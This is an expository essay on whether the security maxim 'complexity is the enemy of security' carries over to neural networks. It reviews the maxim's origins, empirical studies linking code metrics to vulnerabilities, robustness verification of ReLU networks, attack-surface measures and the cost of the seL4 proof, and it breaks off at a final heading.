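# Does Complexity Defeat Assurance in Neural Networks?

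## The maxim, and what it would mean for a neural network

Computer security engineers often say that complexity is the enemy of security. The more parts a system has, and the more ways those parts interact, the harder it is to justify confidence that an attacker cannot misuse it. Engineers learned this from operating systems and network protocols, which people design and write line by line. For a neural network, programmers write only a short program that multiplies and adds. An automatic training procedure then adjusts the numbers used in those multiplications, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The largest networks have many billions of parameters. If the maxim applies to neural networks, guarantees about networks this large are probably hard to obtain. Whether it applies depends on exactly what the maxim claims and on what counts as complexity in a network.

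*Assurance* here means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system has a stated property. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it similarly in its glossary entry *security assurance*, as grounds for justified confidence that a security or privacy claim holds or will hold. A *specification* is a precise statement of that property.

### Where the maxim comes from

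The idea is older than its best-known wording. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how one computer could hold secrets at several levels of classification while people without full clearance used it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that the panel's answer was to route every attempt by a program to reach data, or another program, through a single checking mechanism. The mechanism must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness somebody can vouch for. Anderson found that GCOS III, an operating system of the day, was far too big to meet the last requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Only the checking mechanism had to be small, and the rest of the system could be any size. Engineers now call such a mechanism a trusted component, meaning the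 part of a system that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first was "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that normal use does not reveal errors that open an improper path to someone's data, because normal users do not try such paths. Finding these errors therefore requires reading the software line by line and examining the hardware, which succeeds only if the design is small and simple.

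The slogan comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who wrote in *A Plea for Simplicity* (1999) that "the worst enemy of security is complexity". The subheading above it makes a separate point, about the people who examine systems: "You can't secure what you don't understand." The essay bases its argument on a contrast with ordinary testing. A tester can watch most products do what they are useful for, but a security product is useful for what it prevents, so a tester who sees nothing go wrong has learned little. Schneier also wrote that no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw, which is too strong, since testers do find some by accident. In *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, Schneier and Vance (2025) restated the principle as two claims, that complex systems are easier to attack than simple ones and that they are harder to secure.

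### The reasoning, step by step

Schneier (2000) gave the fullest version of the argument in a newsletter a few months after the essay. All software contains bugs, more software contains more of them, and some of them affect security. Large systems have to be modular, and security often fails where two modules meet. Word processors and spreadsheets, for instance, became a security problem once viruses could travel inside documents. Testing gets harder as the number of combinations rises. Past a certain point, nobody can understand the whole system at once. Every stage that an analyst must examine, from specification to daily use, becomes more complicated, and a single weakness anywhere can compromise the whole system.

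Only the step about combinations comes with arithmetic. Ferguson and Schneier gave it in general form in *A Cryptographic Evaluation of IPsec*, a 1999 review of a family of protocols for protecting internet traffic. If a system has n options, each with two settings, it has 2ⁿ configurations, and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of options might interact in some way the designers did not foresee. Ten options give 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations. Thirty options give 435 pairs and about a billion configurations. At one minute per test, testing every configuration would take 17 hours for the smaller system and about 2,000 years for the larger one.

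Ferguson and Schneier added that real systems are "not quite so bad". Many options are independent of each other, and a designer who divides a system into modules with clean interfaces can greatly reduce its effective complexity without giving up features. Bellovin (2020), in lecture slides, gave a rough formula for the reduction. If every line of code might interact with every other, the effort of understanding n lines grows as n². Dividing the code into m modules, each with an interface of size ε, reduces the effort to about m(n/m)² + (mε)². For 10,000 lines in 100 modules with ten-line interfaces, this reduces the number of possible interactions from a hundred million to two million.

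A more basic objection to the arithmetic is that 2ⁿ counts the tests needed for exhaustive testing, while a single proof can cover many cases. If every request for data passes through a single access check, and none of the thirty options in the example changes that check, then one proof about the check covers all billion configurations. Anderson's panel was counting on this kind of proof. An exponential number of cases makes exhaustive testing impossible, but it does not settle how much work assurance by proof would take.

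Ferguson and Schneier acknowledged that simple systems also fail badly. They replied that simple failures are simple to avoid and often simple to fix, so they persist because people do not apply what they know, while with complex systems "we do not really know how to handle it". Their whole argument is a judgment from experience, accompanied by a close reading of one protocol family but no measurements. Other people provided measurements by comparing code with vulnerability records and tracking the resources that proofs required.

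### Three claims in one slogan

The authors above move freely between three claims that can be true or false separately.

The *flaw claim* is that complex systems contain more flaws. In its mild form, the number of flaws grows in proportion to the system's size, and in its strong form, it grows faster. Schneier asserted the strong form, but his best-known illustration supports only the mild one. He predicted that Windows 2000, with somewhere between 35 and 60 million lines of code, would have more security bugs than Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 98 combined. By his own figures, those two had 34.5 million lines in total, so the prediction would come true even if the number of bugs per line stayed the same.

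The *effort claim* is that the effort of assurance grows faster than a system's size, so a system twice as big takes more than twice the work to check. This could hold even for a system with no flaws, because the people checking it don't know in advance that it has none.

The *ceiling claim* is that beyond some size, assurance is impossible. Ferguson and Schneier made this claim about IPsec, which offered two machines four ways to authenticate a packet of data, with only minor differences between them. They judged the whole system to be well beyond what anyone could analyze or implement properly "with current methodologies", and recommended removing one of its two modes and one of its two protocols. A ceiling of this kind depends on the methods people have, and it moves when those methods improve. Needing a lot of money or effort does not by itself create a ceiling if somebody is willing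 to supply it.

The flaw claim is about security, and the other two are about assurance. A system may be free of flaws even if no one can show it. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", experts whom an owner invites to break into a system. If they get in, the owner knows of a flaw, but if they fail, the system's security is still unknown, because a better team might have succeeded. In 1972 this second case was hypothetical, because the panel knew of no tiger team that had failed. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorized use. This is a negative requirement, and to prove that a system meets it, one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat.

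Assurance can also exist without security, if the proved property is too narrow. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may produce false confidence in the system as a whole. Assurance also requires a specification to check the system against. Ferguson and Schneier complained that the IPsec documents never stated what IPsec was supposed to achieve, so reviewers had to guess its goals from the design.

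### What is complex about a network

Ordinary measures of software complexity are nearly useless on a neural network. A common one is cyclomatic complexity, which the blog post *Complexity is insecurity* (2009) describes as roughly the number of conditional branches in a program. The program that runs a basic network is a loop that multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the outputs to the next layer. The same few dozen lines can run a network with a thousand parameters or a billion, so both have the same low cyclomatic complexity.

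A neural network does have many branches if its units count as branches. Much of the research on verification concerns *ReLU networks*, whose units output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Each unit acts as a small conditional that passes z on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But n units have 2ⁿ patterns of activity, the same count that Ferguson and Schneier reached for n options. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains this worst case and describes work on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each had 300 ReLU units, and 2³⁰⁰ is roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. The researchers still proved various properties of these networks. Their solver, Reluplex, first solved only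 the linear part, ignoring the ReLU conditions. It then looked for units whose conditions the solution violated and repaired them, as *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, explains. Here too, the proofs took less work than the number of possible cases would suggest, at least for small networks.

The usual remedy for complexity is harder to apply to neural networks. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, so there are none of the narrow interfaces that score well under Bellovin's formula. There is also no obvious candidate for Anderson's small checking mechanism, since any parameter may affect any output.

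### The robustness property

According to the blog post on cyclomatic complexity, the branches to worry about are the ones that programs rarely take, because users in effect test the common ones every day. For a network, the equivalent of a rarely taken branch is an *adversarial input*, which somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make the network give the wrong answer. A network can do well on every ordinary test image and still misclassify one with a few imperceptibly changed pixels. Ordinary use does not reveal this, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder gave about improper access paths.

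Researchers most often try to prove that no such inputs exist near a given input. A network is robust at an input x, for a *perturbation radius* r, if it assigns every x′ within distance r of x the same class as x. Distance often means the largest change to any single number in the input, so each pixel of an image may shift by up to r in either direction.

A verifier can check this using the score the network gives each class. Let t be the class with the highest score at x. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) takes each other class in turn and minimizes the score for t minus the score for that class over all permitted x′. If every minimum is above zero, no permitted change can alter the answer. With ten classes, there are nine minimizations to solve.

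The property is precise, but weaker than it may sound. It does not require the answer to be correct, so a network that labels every picture "cat" is robust everywhere. The property is also local, meaning that it applies to one input x at a time. Any network that distinguishes between classes must lack the property at some inputs, because inputs close to the boundary between two classes can always be pushed across that boundary.

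### Verifiers, and a network small enough to check by hand

A *sound* verifier never declares a false property proved. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always proves or refutes the property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey written from the standpoint of formal verification, describes completeness as freedom from false alarms, meaning that the verifier never rejects a network that has the property. Incomplete verifiers give up this guarantee to save time, so they may stop without a verdict on a property that is true. Programs that only search for adversarial inputs are like the tiger team, because failing to find such an input does not prove that none exists.

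A toy example shows the difference. Let a network have one input x, two ReLU units and the score

s(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

and let it answer "A" when s is positive and "B" when s is negative. Is it robust at x = 0 with radius 1? The permitted inputs run from −1 to 1. Both units are *unstable*, meaning that each is active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others.

A quick verifier might bound each unit's output between 0 and 1, which guarantees only that s is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is below zero, it doesn't prove that the network is robust. The verifier used a *relaxation*, a simpler over-estimate of what the network can output, and it was too loose because it allowed both units to reach 1 at the same time, which never happens. A complete verifier can instead split the problem into two cases. The score is 1.5 − x for x ≥ 0 and 1.5 + x for x ≤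 0. Neither falls below 0.5 in the permitted range, so the network is robust. A better relaxation can prove this without splitting. Between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs at most (1 + x)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These limits always add up to 1, so s is at least 0.5.

The same network, with the same parameters, is easier to verify at x = 3, again with radius 1. Between 2 and 4, one unit is always active and the other is always inactive, so the score is the straight line 1.5 − x. The score stays below zero, so the answer is "B" throughout, and proving this requires no case analysis or relaxation.

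The example is also relevant to Schneier's remark about understanding. Splitting into cases is mechanical, so a computer can do it and produce a proof that others can check, even if nobody understands why the network computes what it does. If this works at scale, people can secure at least some things they do not understand.

### Candidate measures of complexity

Several quantities could therefore play the part that lines of code play in software:

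- The number of parameters is the easiest to look up and is what people usually mean by the size of a model. As the toy example shows, it can stay fixed while the difficulty of the proof changes.
- Depth, the number of layers, matters to verifiers that use relaxations. Each layer starts from the over-estimates of the one before, so looseness tends to build up.
- The number of unstable units is closest to the number of cases a complete verifier may face. It depends on the input, on the radius and on how the network was trained, and it can never exceed the number of ReLU units.
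- Input dimension is the count of numbers that go in. A color image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, and an attacker may change them all at once.
- The length of the specification is one line for robustness, whatever the size of the network. For a requirement such as "never gives dangerous advice" nobody has a precise statement of any length, and a reviewer is back where Ferguson and Schneier were with IPsec.

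These measures of complexity don't always rise together. A network with more parameters may have fewer unstable units, and two networks of equal size may take inputs of very different dimension. A finding that assurance gets harder as "complexity" rises means little unless we know which measure rose.

### What it would take to obey, escape or worsen

For each of the three claims, a network could follow the pattern engineers report for software, not follow it, or show it more severely.

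| | Obeys | Escapes | Worsens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw claim | Larger networks give way to attack more often, at the same radius and the same effort by the attacker | Larger networks give way as often as small ones, or less | Weaknesses multiply with size faster than flaws do in software |
| Cost claim | The cost of a proof grows faster than the network, about as steeply as for software | The cost keeps pace with size, or depends on something that need not grow with size | The cost climbs more steeply than for software, for example exponentially |
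| Ceiling claim | Present methods give out at some size, and the largest networks in use lie beyond it, as the largest programs do | Some method gives assurance at any size that people build | Methods give out at sizes too small for useful work, with no small trusted component to fall back on |

An answer for one row does not settle the others. Larger networks might resist attack better yet be impossible to prove anything about, in which case they would escape the claim about flaws but still face the ceiling. The answer also depends on the property, since proving robustness at one image establishes much less than proving that a whole system is safe to use. The "worse than software" comparison in the right-hand column needs a baseline measurement of how flaws and the effort of proving things grow in software, where the record is longer and more mixed than the maxim suggests.

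## Vulnerability counts, code metrics and attack surface in ordinary software

Researchers can test the flaw claim directly in ordinary software. They measure the complexity of each piece of a program, then check which pieces developers later repaired because of a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If complex code is more likely to contain vulnerabilities, the repaired pieces should tend to be more complex than the rest. This method provides little evidence about the effort and ceiling claims.

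### How closely vulnerabilities follow complexity

In an early test of the maxim, *Is complexity really the enemy of software security?*, Shin and Williams (2008) computed nine complexity metrics for Mozilla's JavaScript engine, the part of a browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The metrics included cyclomatic complexity, a rough count of the branches in the code.

None of the nine metrics had a rank correlation above 0.30 with security problems. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. At 0.30, one ordering accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The correlations were statistically significant, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Functions (named blocks of code) with vulnerabilities were also more complex than those with ordinary bugs. But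 Shin and Williams thought researchers might need new metrics for the kind of complexity that leads to security problems.

A much larger system gave almost the same figure. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) studied the binaries (compiled program files) of Windows Vista, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Of all their metrics, the number of times engineers had edited a binary correlated best with its number of vulnerabilities, at 0.292. Total lines of code came next at 0.281, and total cyclomatic complexity reached 0.276. *Churn*, the number of lines that developers added, changed or deleted during development, reached 0.254. The number of engineers who had worked on the binary and since left the company correlated slightly better, at 0.270, perhaps because they took knowledge of its structure with them.

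Those metrics describe each piece of code mostly in isolation, while Schneier's argument was also about how pieces interact. Engineers call the dependence of one piece on another *coupling*. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture Coupling and Software Vulnerabilities* (Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) measured coupling in 16,268 source files of Google's Chrome browser. Developers had changed 290 of these files to fix 185 vulnerabilities. Coupling is direct when one file uses another, and indirect when the dependence runs through a chain of other files. It is cyclic when the chain leads back to the first file, so developers may have to change all the files in the loop together.

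One large cyclic group held 44% of the files and almost 70% of the vulnerable ones, so a file in the group was about three times as likely to be vulnerable as a file outside it. Yet the correlation between belonging to the group and being vulnerable was only 0.07. The correlation with vulnerability was 0.11 for cyclomatic complexity, 0.14 for the number of other files a file uses directly, and highest for churn, at 0.18.

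These correlations understate the strength of the relationship because vulnerable files are so rare. Even if all 290 vulnerable files had ranked above every other file in complexity, the rank correlation would have been only about 0.23, since a yes-or-no label with so few yeses cannot closely match a full ranking. Lagerström and colleagues correlated logarithms instead of ranks, but a similar limit applies, about a third for a measure with a bell-shaped distribution. Their result is better described as a tripled risk than as a correlation of 0.07.

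Other results are less consistent. Lagerström and colleagues report that Morrison and colleagues found no significant relation between complexity and vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, but that Chowdhury and Zulkernine used complexity and coupling to identify most of the vulnerable files in Firefox, with a tolerable number of false alarms.

### Finding the vulnerable code in advance

A harder test is to predict which code will turn out to be vulnerable. Such predictions are measured by *recall*, the share of vulnerable files that the model flags, and *precision*, the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. A model that flags every file has perfect recall but very low precision.

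Shin and Williams, in *An empirical model to predict security vulnerabilities using code complexity metrics* (2008), used nine complexity metrics to predict which functions were vulnerable. Their model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the sound functions, but it missed more than 79% of the vulnerable ones.

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), Shin, Meneely and colleagues then studied two bigger projects, Firefox and the Linux kernel. The Firefox data covered 34 releases over four years, each with more than two million lines of code. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, was Red Hat's version, with 13,568 files and 258 known vulnerabilities. They used 28 metrics of three types: complexity (including coupling), churn, and developer activity, such as how many people had changed a file and whether those people also worked together elsewhere.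 For Firefox, they trained each model on earlier releases and tested it on the next one, as a security team would have to. They had only one release of the kernel, so they repeatedly trained on nine-tenths of the files and tested on the rest.

Shin and colleagues compared vulnerable files with other files in Firefox and the Linux kernel. At least 24 of their 28 metrics differed in the expected direction in both projects. They counted a prediction as successful if it found at least 70% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged at most 25% of the others. With complexity metrics alone, more than half of the predictions for Firefox succeeded, but none of the 100 predictions for the kernel did. Models based on code churn or developer activity succeeded more than half the time for both projects.

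| Study and system | What the model used | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, Firefox | Complexity only | 76–86% | Under 5% |
| Shin and colleagues, Firefox | Churn, developer activity, or all three types | 68–88% | Under 5% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, Vista | Churn, complexity, dependency counts and company structure | About 20% at best | 67% at best |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, Vista | Which other binaries each binary relies on | 40% | 60% |

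Precision on Firefox is very low because vulnerable files are rare. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either project had a known vulnerability, so a model that labeled every file safe would be right more than 98.6% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 files are vulnerable, a model that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags a quarter of the sound files will raise 2,475 false alarms, a precision of about 3%. In one Firefox release, the model flagged 2,640 files, and Shin and colleagues calculated that an engineer inspecting one file a day would need more than seven years to get through them.

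The Vista models, by contrast, flagged few binaries and missed most of the vulnerable ones. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Shin and colleagues trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and sound files, which makes a model flag more files, while Zimmermann and colleagues kept vulnerable binaries as rare in training as they were in Vista. The Vista models were more useful for ranking. Among the ten binaries that each model rated most suspect, between 42% and 62% were vulnerable, depending on the type of metric.

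The model in the last row of the table used only the names of the other binaries that each binary relied on, with no measure of complexity, and it doubled the recall. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that these names indicate what a binary is for. Binaries that connect to the internet, for instance, rely on similar components and face similar attacks. If this explanation is right, what a piece of software does may matter more to its security record than how complicated it is.

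### Complexity or size?

Longer files tend to have more branches, more edits, more links to other files and more places where a flaw could be. A correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities may therefore show only that more code contains more flaws, which is the mild form of the flaw claim. In Chrome, lines of code correlated at 0.80 with both cyclomatic complexity and churn. Lagerström and colleagues could not put such closely related measures into one statistical model, so they kept churn and dropped the other two. They acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of the three measures.

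In the Firefox study, the models that used only complexity metrics flagged between 22% and 34% of the files, but these files contained between 74% and 85% of the code, so the models had mostly picked out the big files. An engineer who inspected the flagged files would have read at most 7% less code than one who found the same share of vulnerabilities by choosing files at random, and for one release would have read 3% more. With models based on churn and developer activity, the engineer would have read between 16% and 42% less.

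Researchers can remove the effect of size by counting vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Doyle and Walden, in *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, did this for fourteen widely used web applications, including WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia. They took one version of each application per week from June 2006 to June 2010 and ran a tool that searches source code for known types of vulnerability. They then asked whether vulnerability density rose with the average cyclomatic complexity of an application's functions.

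The correlation varied by application. It was strongly positive for five of them, up to 0.79, and strongly negative for three, down to −0.84. Doyle and Walden also scored each project from 0 to 4 for public signs of attention to security, such as an address for reporting problems or guidelines for writing secure code. Only one of the six projects that scored above 2 had a positive correlation, compared with five of the other eight. Teams that take security seriously may be able to write more complex code without making it less secure. However, fourteen projects is a small sample, and successive weekly versions of an application are nearly identical, so the hundreds of data points behind each correlation provide much less evidence than hundreds of independent ones would.

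In the same study, the number of vulnerabilities that the tool found did not grow faster than the code. The fourteen applications together grew by 73% in four years, from about 685,000 to 1.18 million lines, while vulnerabilities grew by only 23%, so the density fell from 28 to 20 per thousand lines. Across all versions, the number of vulnerabilities rose roughly in proportion to size. *Symposium Summary*, Modelo-Howard's account of a talk by the security consultant Ronald Ritchey, mentions a similar result for ordinary bugs. The company Coverity analyzed 55 million lines from 250 open-source projects and found a strong linear relationship between lines of code and faults. A linear relationship is consistent with the mild form of the flaw claim but not with the strong form.

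Ferguson and Schneier arrived at 2ⁿ configurations by counting configuration options, so these options allow a closer test of their original argument. In the Linux kernel, programmers use a directive called #ifdef to include code only if a particular option is switched on. A programmer who edits a function containing #ifdefs has to keep several versions of it in mind. Ferreira, Malik and colleagues (2016), in *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?*, examined 233,903 kernel functions, of which 1,170 had needed a security fix. The vulnerable functions contained three times as many #ifdefs on average, 0.15 against 0.049.

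Function size may explain most of this difference. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that size did not account for it, because adding size to their statistical model barely changed the predicted odds. But the model's weight on #ifdefs was tiny to begin with, and by their own figures it fell about fiftyfold once they added size. The number of #ifdefs was also nearly useless as a predictor, partly because 96% of functions have none. The models labeled functions as safe in 99% of cases.

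### Where people look

All of these studies except Doyle and Walden's rely on vulnerabilities that somebody found and reported, so code that gets more scrutiny will appear to have more flaws even if it doesn't. Ferreira and colleagues probably found a case of this. They also counted the options that must be on for a function to be included in the kernel, and they expected vulnerable functions to depend on more of them. Instead, vulnerable functions depended on fewer, 2.3 on average against 3.5 for the rest. They suspect that a function that depends on few options ends up on more computers, where more people can find its flaws and more attackers can exploit them.

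A scanning tool applies the same rules to every line, so a program's popularity does not affect its vulnerability count. But when Doyle and Walden's group checked the tool's reports for two applications by hand, 18% were false alarms, and nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the tool missed.

Comparisons between whole systems are also difficult because different people build them. Ritchey's talk included two cases in which more code did not bring more vulnerabilities. Ozment and Schechter found no correlation between the two in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Michael Howard of Microsoft pointed out that Vista was larger than Windows XP but had half as many vulnerabilities, which he credited to safer development practices. When Ritchey plotted successive versions of Windows, vulnerabilities did rise with lines of code, but he warned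 that popularity, the developers' resources and economic incentives might all have influenced the result.

How people divide the work can also affect security. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of the Red Hat kernel by Meneely and Williams, in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files. Some of this gap may again arise because more developers work on big, central files. But the gap is far larger than any difference that code complexity produced in these studies.

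### Attack surface

Exposure can be measured directly by looking at a system's *attack surface*, the set of ways an outsider can send data to the system or receive data from it. Attack surface differs from size. A million lines of code that an outsider can reach only through one narrow interface may have a smaller attack surface than a thousand lines that accept requests from anywhere.

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs or reported vulnerabilities. They sorted these opportunities along three dimensions: the targets an attacker wants to control and the "enablers" that help reach them, the channels and protocols through which the attacker communicates with the system, and access rights. A single system's score means nothing by itself, but comparing scores can suggest that one version of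 a system is more exposed than another.

This early method began with a list of features that attackers had often used, so it relied heavily on expert knowledge. According to Mobility Engineering Tech, in *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System*, that meant knowing minute details of specific programs. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing replaced the list with a general definition, which has four ingredients:

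- Entry points are the functions through which data comes into the program from outside.
- Exit points are the functions through which data leaves it.
- Channels are the connections that an attacker can use to reach the program, such as a network port.
- Untrusted data items are things like files that an attacker can write to and the program reads, or the reverse.

Some of these are more useful to an attacker than others, so Manadhata and Wing weighted each one by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. Suppose mail server A has 30 entry points, all of which require a login and run with ordinary privileges. Mail server B has only 10, but they require no login and run with administrator privileges. Let damage potential be 3 for ordinary privileges and 6 for administrator privileges, and let effort be 3 with a login and 1 without. Each of A's entry points then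 counts 3/3 = 1, for a total of 30. Each of B's counts 6/1 = 6, for a total of 60, so B has twice the attack surface of A despite having a third as many entry points.

The comparison depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If an administrator's powers were rated only 3, the two servers would tie. If A also listens on three channels and B on one, A is more exposed in one respect and B in another, and somebody has to decide which matters more. The approach is still in use. Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) built a score between 0 and 1 on the same ratio of damage to effort in *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems*.

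Researchers have done more to define attack surface than to show that reducing it leads to fewer vulnerabilities. Howard and colleagues measured seven versions of Windows, Manadhata and Wing measured four versions of Linux, and both rankings matched existing beliefs about which versions were safer. This is weak support, because the measure's designers knew those beliefs too. The group also compared two mail servers and two file-transfer programs. To validate the metric, they surveyed expert users and did a statistical analysis, according to an abstract catalogued as *Security Bulletins*. A survey can show that experts find the measure sensible, but not that it predicts attacks. Security bulletins provide more direct evidence, although they list only the flaws that somebody found.

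If two systems have equally good code and equally determined attackers, the one with the smaller attack surface should suffer fewer successful attacks. This prediction is hard to test properly because real systems almost never match that closely. The measure is most useful to a developer comparing two versions of one program, where the code and the attackers are at least similar.

### Complexity in organizations

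Code metrics leave out much of what Schneier meant by a system, including the people who run it and the other systems around it. Schneier and Vance discussed two 2025 studies that applied the maxim to whole organizations. Both counted data breaches, in which outsiders or unauthorized staff obtained protected data, rather than the code flaws counted in the studies above.

Liang and colleagues studied mergers, which join computer systems that nobody designed to work together. They followed 5,072 public companies in the United States from 2004 to 2021 and found that companies that made more acquisitions had more breaches. The increase was larger when the two companies were in different lines of business, as one would expect if unlike systems are harder to combine. Two other findings fit this explanation less well. Mergers that got more media coverage were followed by more breaches, which suggests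 that attackers learn about mergers from the news. Buying a more vulnerable company led to fewer breaches than buying a less vulnerable one, perhaps because buyers take more care when they can see a problem.

Companies that buy others may differ from companies that do not, so it is useful to look at when breaches occur. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, compared how breaches changed around hospital mergers between 2010 and 2022 with how they changed in a comparison group over the same period. In the two years after a merger, breaches more than doubled among the hospitals involved. This makes it more likely that mergers cause breaches, but not necessarily through complexity. Mergers could also distract staff or attract attackers.

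The other 2025 study, by Tanriverdi and colleagues, is more interesting for the maxim because it separates two things people usually call complexity. It calls a system *complicated* if its many parts interact in structured, predictable ways, and *complex* if the parts interact in ad hoc ways. The researchers examined 445 US hospital groups from 2009 to 2017. Complicatedness in medical services, computer systems and management contributed most to breaches, and ad hoc interactions made its effect worse. Groups with the greatest variety of referrals between their hospitals were 29% more likely than average to suffer a breach, according to *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*, a news story by Texas McCombs, part of Tanriverdi's university.

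Tanriverdi and colleagues also estimated that installing a central data platform reduced breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated hospital groups. The platform converts each hospital's records into a common format and routes all sharing through one controlled system. It adds components and dependencies, so the whole becomes more complex by a simple count of parts. The reduction is still consistent with Bellovin's formula, because the platform narrows the interfaces between hospitals. The estimate could be too high, because hospital groups that can afford such a platform may also spend more on security in general.

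Variety in software and hardware has no consistent effect either. Mohsin, Farokhnia Hamedani and Iyer (2025), in *Data Breach Risk of IT Heterogeneity and IT Centrality in Multi-Branch Corporations*, compared 456 corporations in the United States and found that those using a wider variety of applications were more likely to suffer a breach, especially if they had a lot of equipment. Zarfsazi and Parekh (2026), in *When complexity Becomes Exposure*, found that more complex software and larger amounts of hardware were associated with more breaches, but a greater variety of hardware was associated with fewer. They attribute the benefit of variety to the danger of a monoculture, in which one flaw affects every machine. However, variety in hardware also strengthened the link between complex software and breaches.

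The evidence supports a weak to moderate association between complexity and security failures, but the strength of the association, and sometimes its direction, depends on the measure used. Size, churn and the number of people involved predict vulnerabilities at least as well as cyclomatic complexity does. Where researchers tracked flaws against size, the number of flaws grew roughly in proportion to size or more slowly, so there is little support here for Schneier's strong version of the claim about flaws. A neural network would therefore be worse than ordinary software in this respect if its weaknesses grew clearly faster than its size.

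## What formal proofs of software have cost

Vulnerability studies test the claim that complex systems contain more flaws. Testing the claims about effort and ceilings requires records of people trying to show that a program is correct, and the best records come from formal proofs. A formal proof is an argument in mathematical logic that a program has a stated property, written in enough detail for a computer to check every step. People write these proofs in a *proof assistant*, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). The part of the assistant that checks proofs is small, and anyone who trusts it can skip reading the proof. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters.

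### What the seL4 proof establishes

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, or operating system kernel that does only a few basic jobs, such as passing messages between programs and controlling their access to memory. Like the small checking mechanism Anderson's panel wanted, its roughly 10,000 lines of C control all access to sensitive hardware.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe the proof as a chain. An abstract specification at the top states what each request to the kernel should do. An executable specification below it adds the design, and the C code sits below that. The proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract one does. Automatic tools match the C code to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. This result,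 called functional correctness, rules out whole classes of flaws, including buffer overflows and code injection.

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits something dangerous. The seL4 group therefore proved further properties of the abstract specification, including integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can read or infer another's data without permission). Since the code does only what the specification allows, these properties also hold for the code, although confidentiality needs extra care. Klein and colleagues found this much faster than proving the properties directly on the code.

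All of this depends on a mathematical model of the processor. The model leaves out caches, the boot process and the passage of time, so the proof does not rule out attacks that deduce secrets from how long an operation takes. The US military research agency DARPA arranged a practical test on a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional attackers started with full control of a Linux system running on top of seL4, but could not break out of it or disturb the rest of the helicopter's software. The same team had successfully attacked earlier versions of the vehicles in DARPA's program. When the tiger team that Anderson imagined failed, the owner learned only that it had found no flaw. Here the owner also has a proof that gives a reason for the failure, and the attack tests whether the proof's assumptions are realistic.

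### The price of one kernel

People often say the seL4 correctness proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser (2025), whose group built the seL4 kernel, corrected both figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. People wrote 165,000 of those lines of proof, and software generated the rest. Nine of the 20 person-years went into libraries that other projects can reuse, such as those for arithmetic on fixed-size numbers. That leaves 11 person-years for seL4 itself, or about 15,000 lines of proof per person per year. The specification took 4,900 lines.

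In an earlier post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, Heiser (2016) put the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at less than $400 per line of code, excluding reusable tools and libraries. For 8,500 lines, that is less than $3.4 million. Pistachio, a similar microkernel with no proof, had cost a third to a half as much. Green Hills, which sells a high-assurance microkernel, estimated its own cost at about $1,000 per line using traditional evaluation and certification.

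Klein and colleagues judged the seL4 proof to be about five times as expensive as ordinary good engineering, though still cheaper than full high-assurance certification. According to Langley, the project's own retrospective found that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and coding. The estimates differ because they compare seL4 with different things and count different work. None of them implies that a program of this size is beyond proof, but they explain why few people tried to prove one. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) reports that proofs of heavily optimized cryptographic code typically take months of work for thousands of lines.

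### How the cost grows

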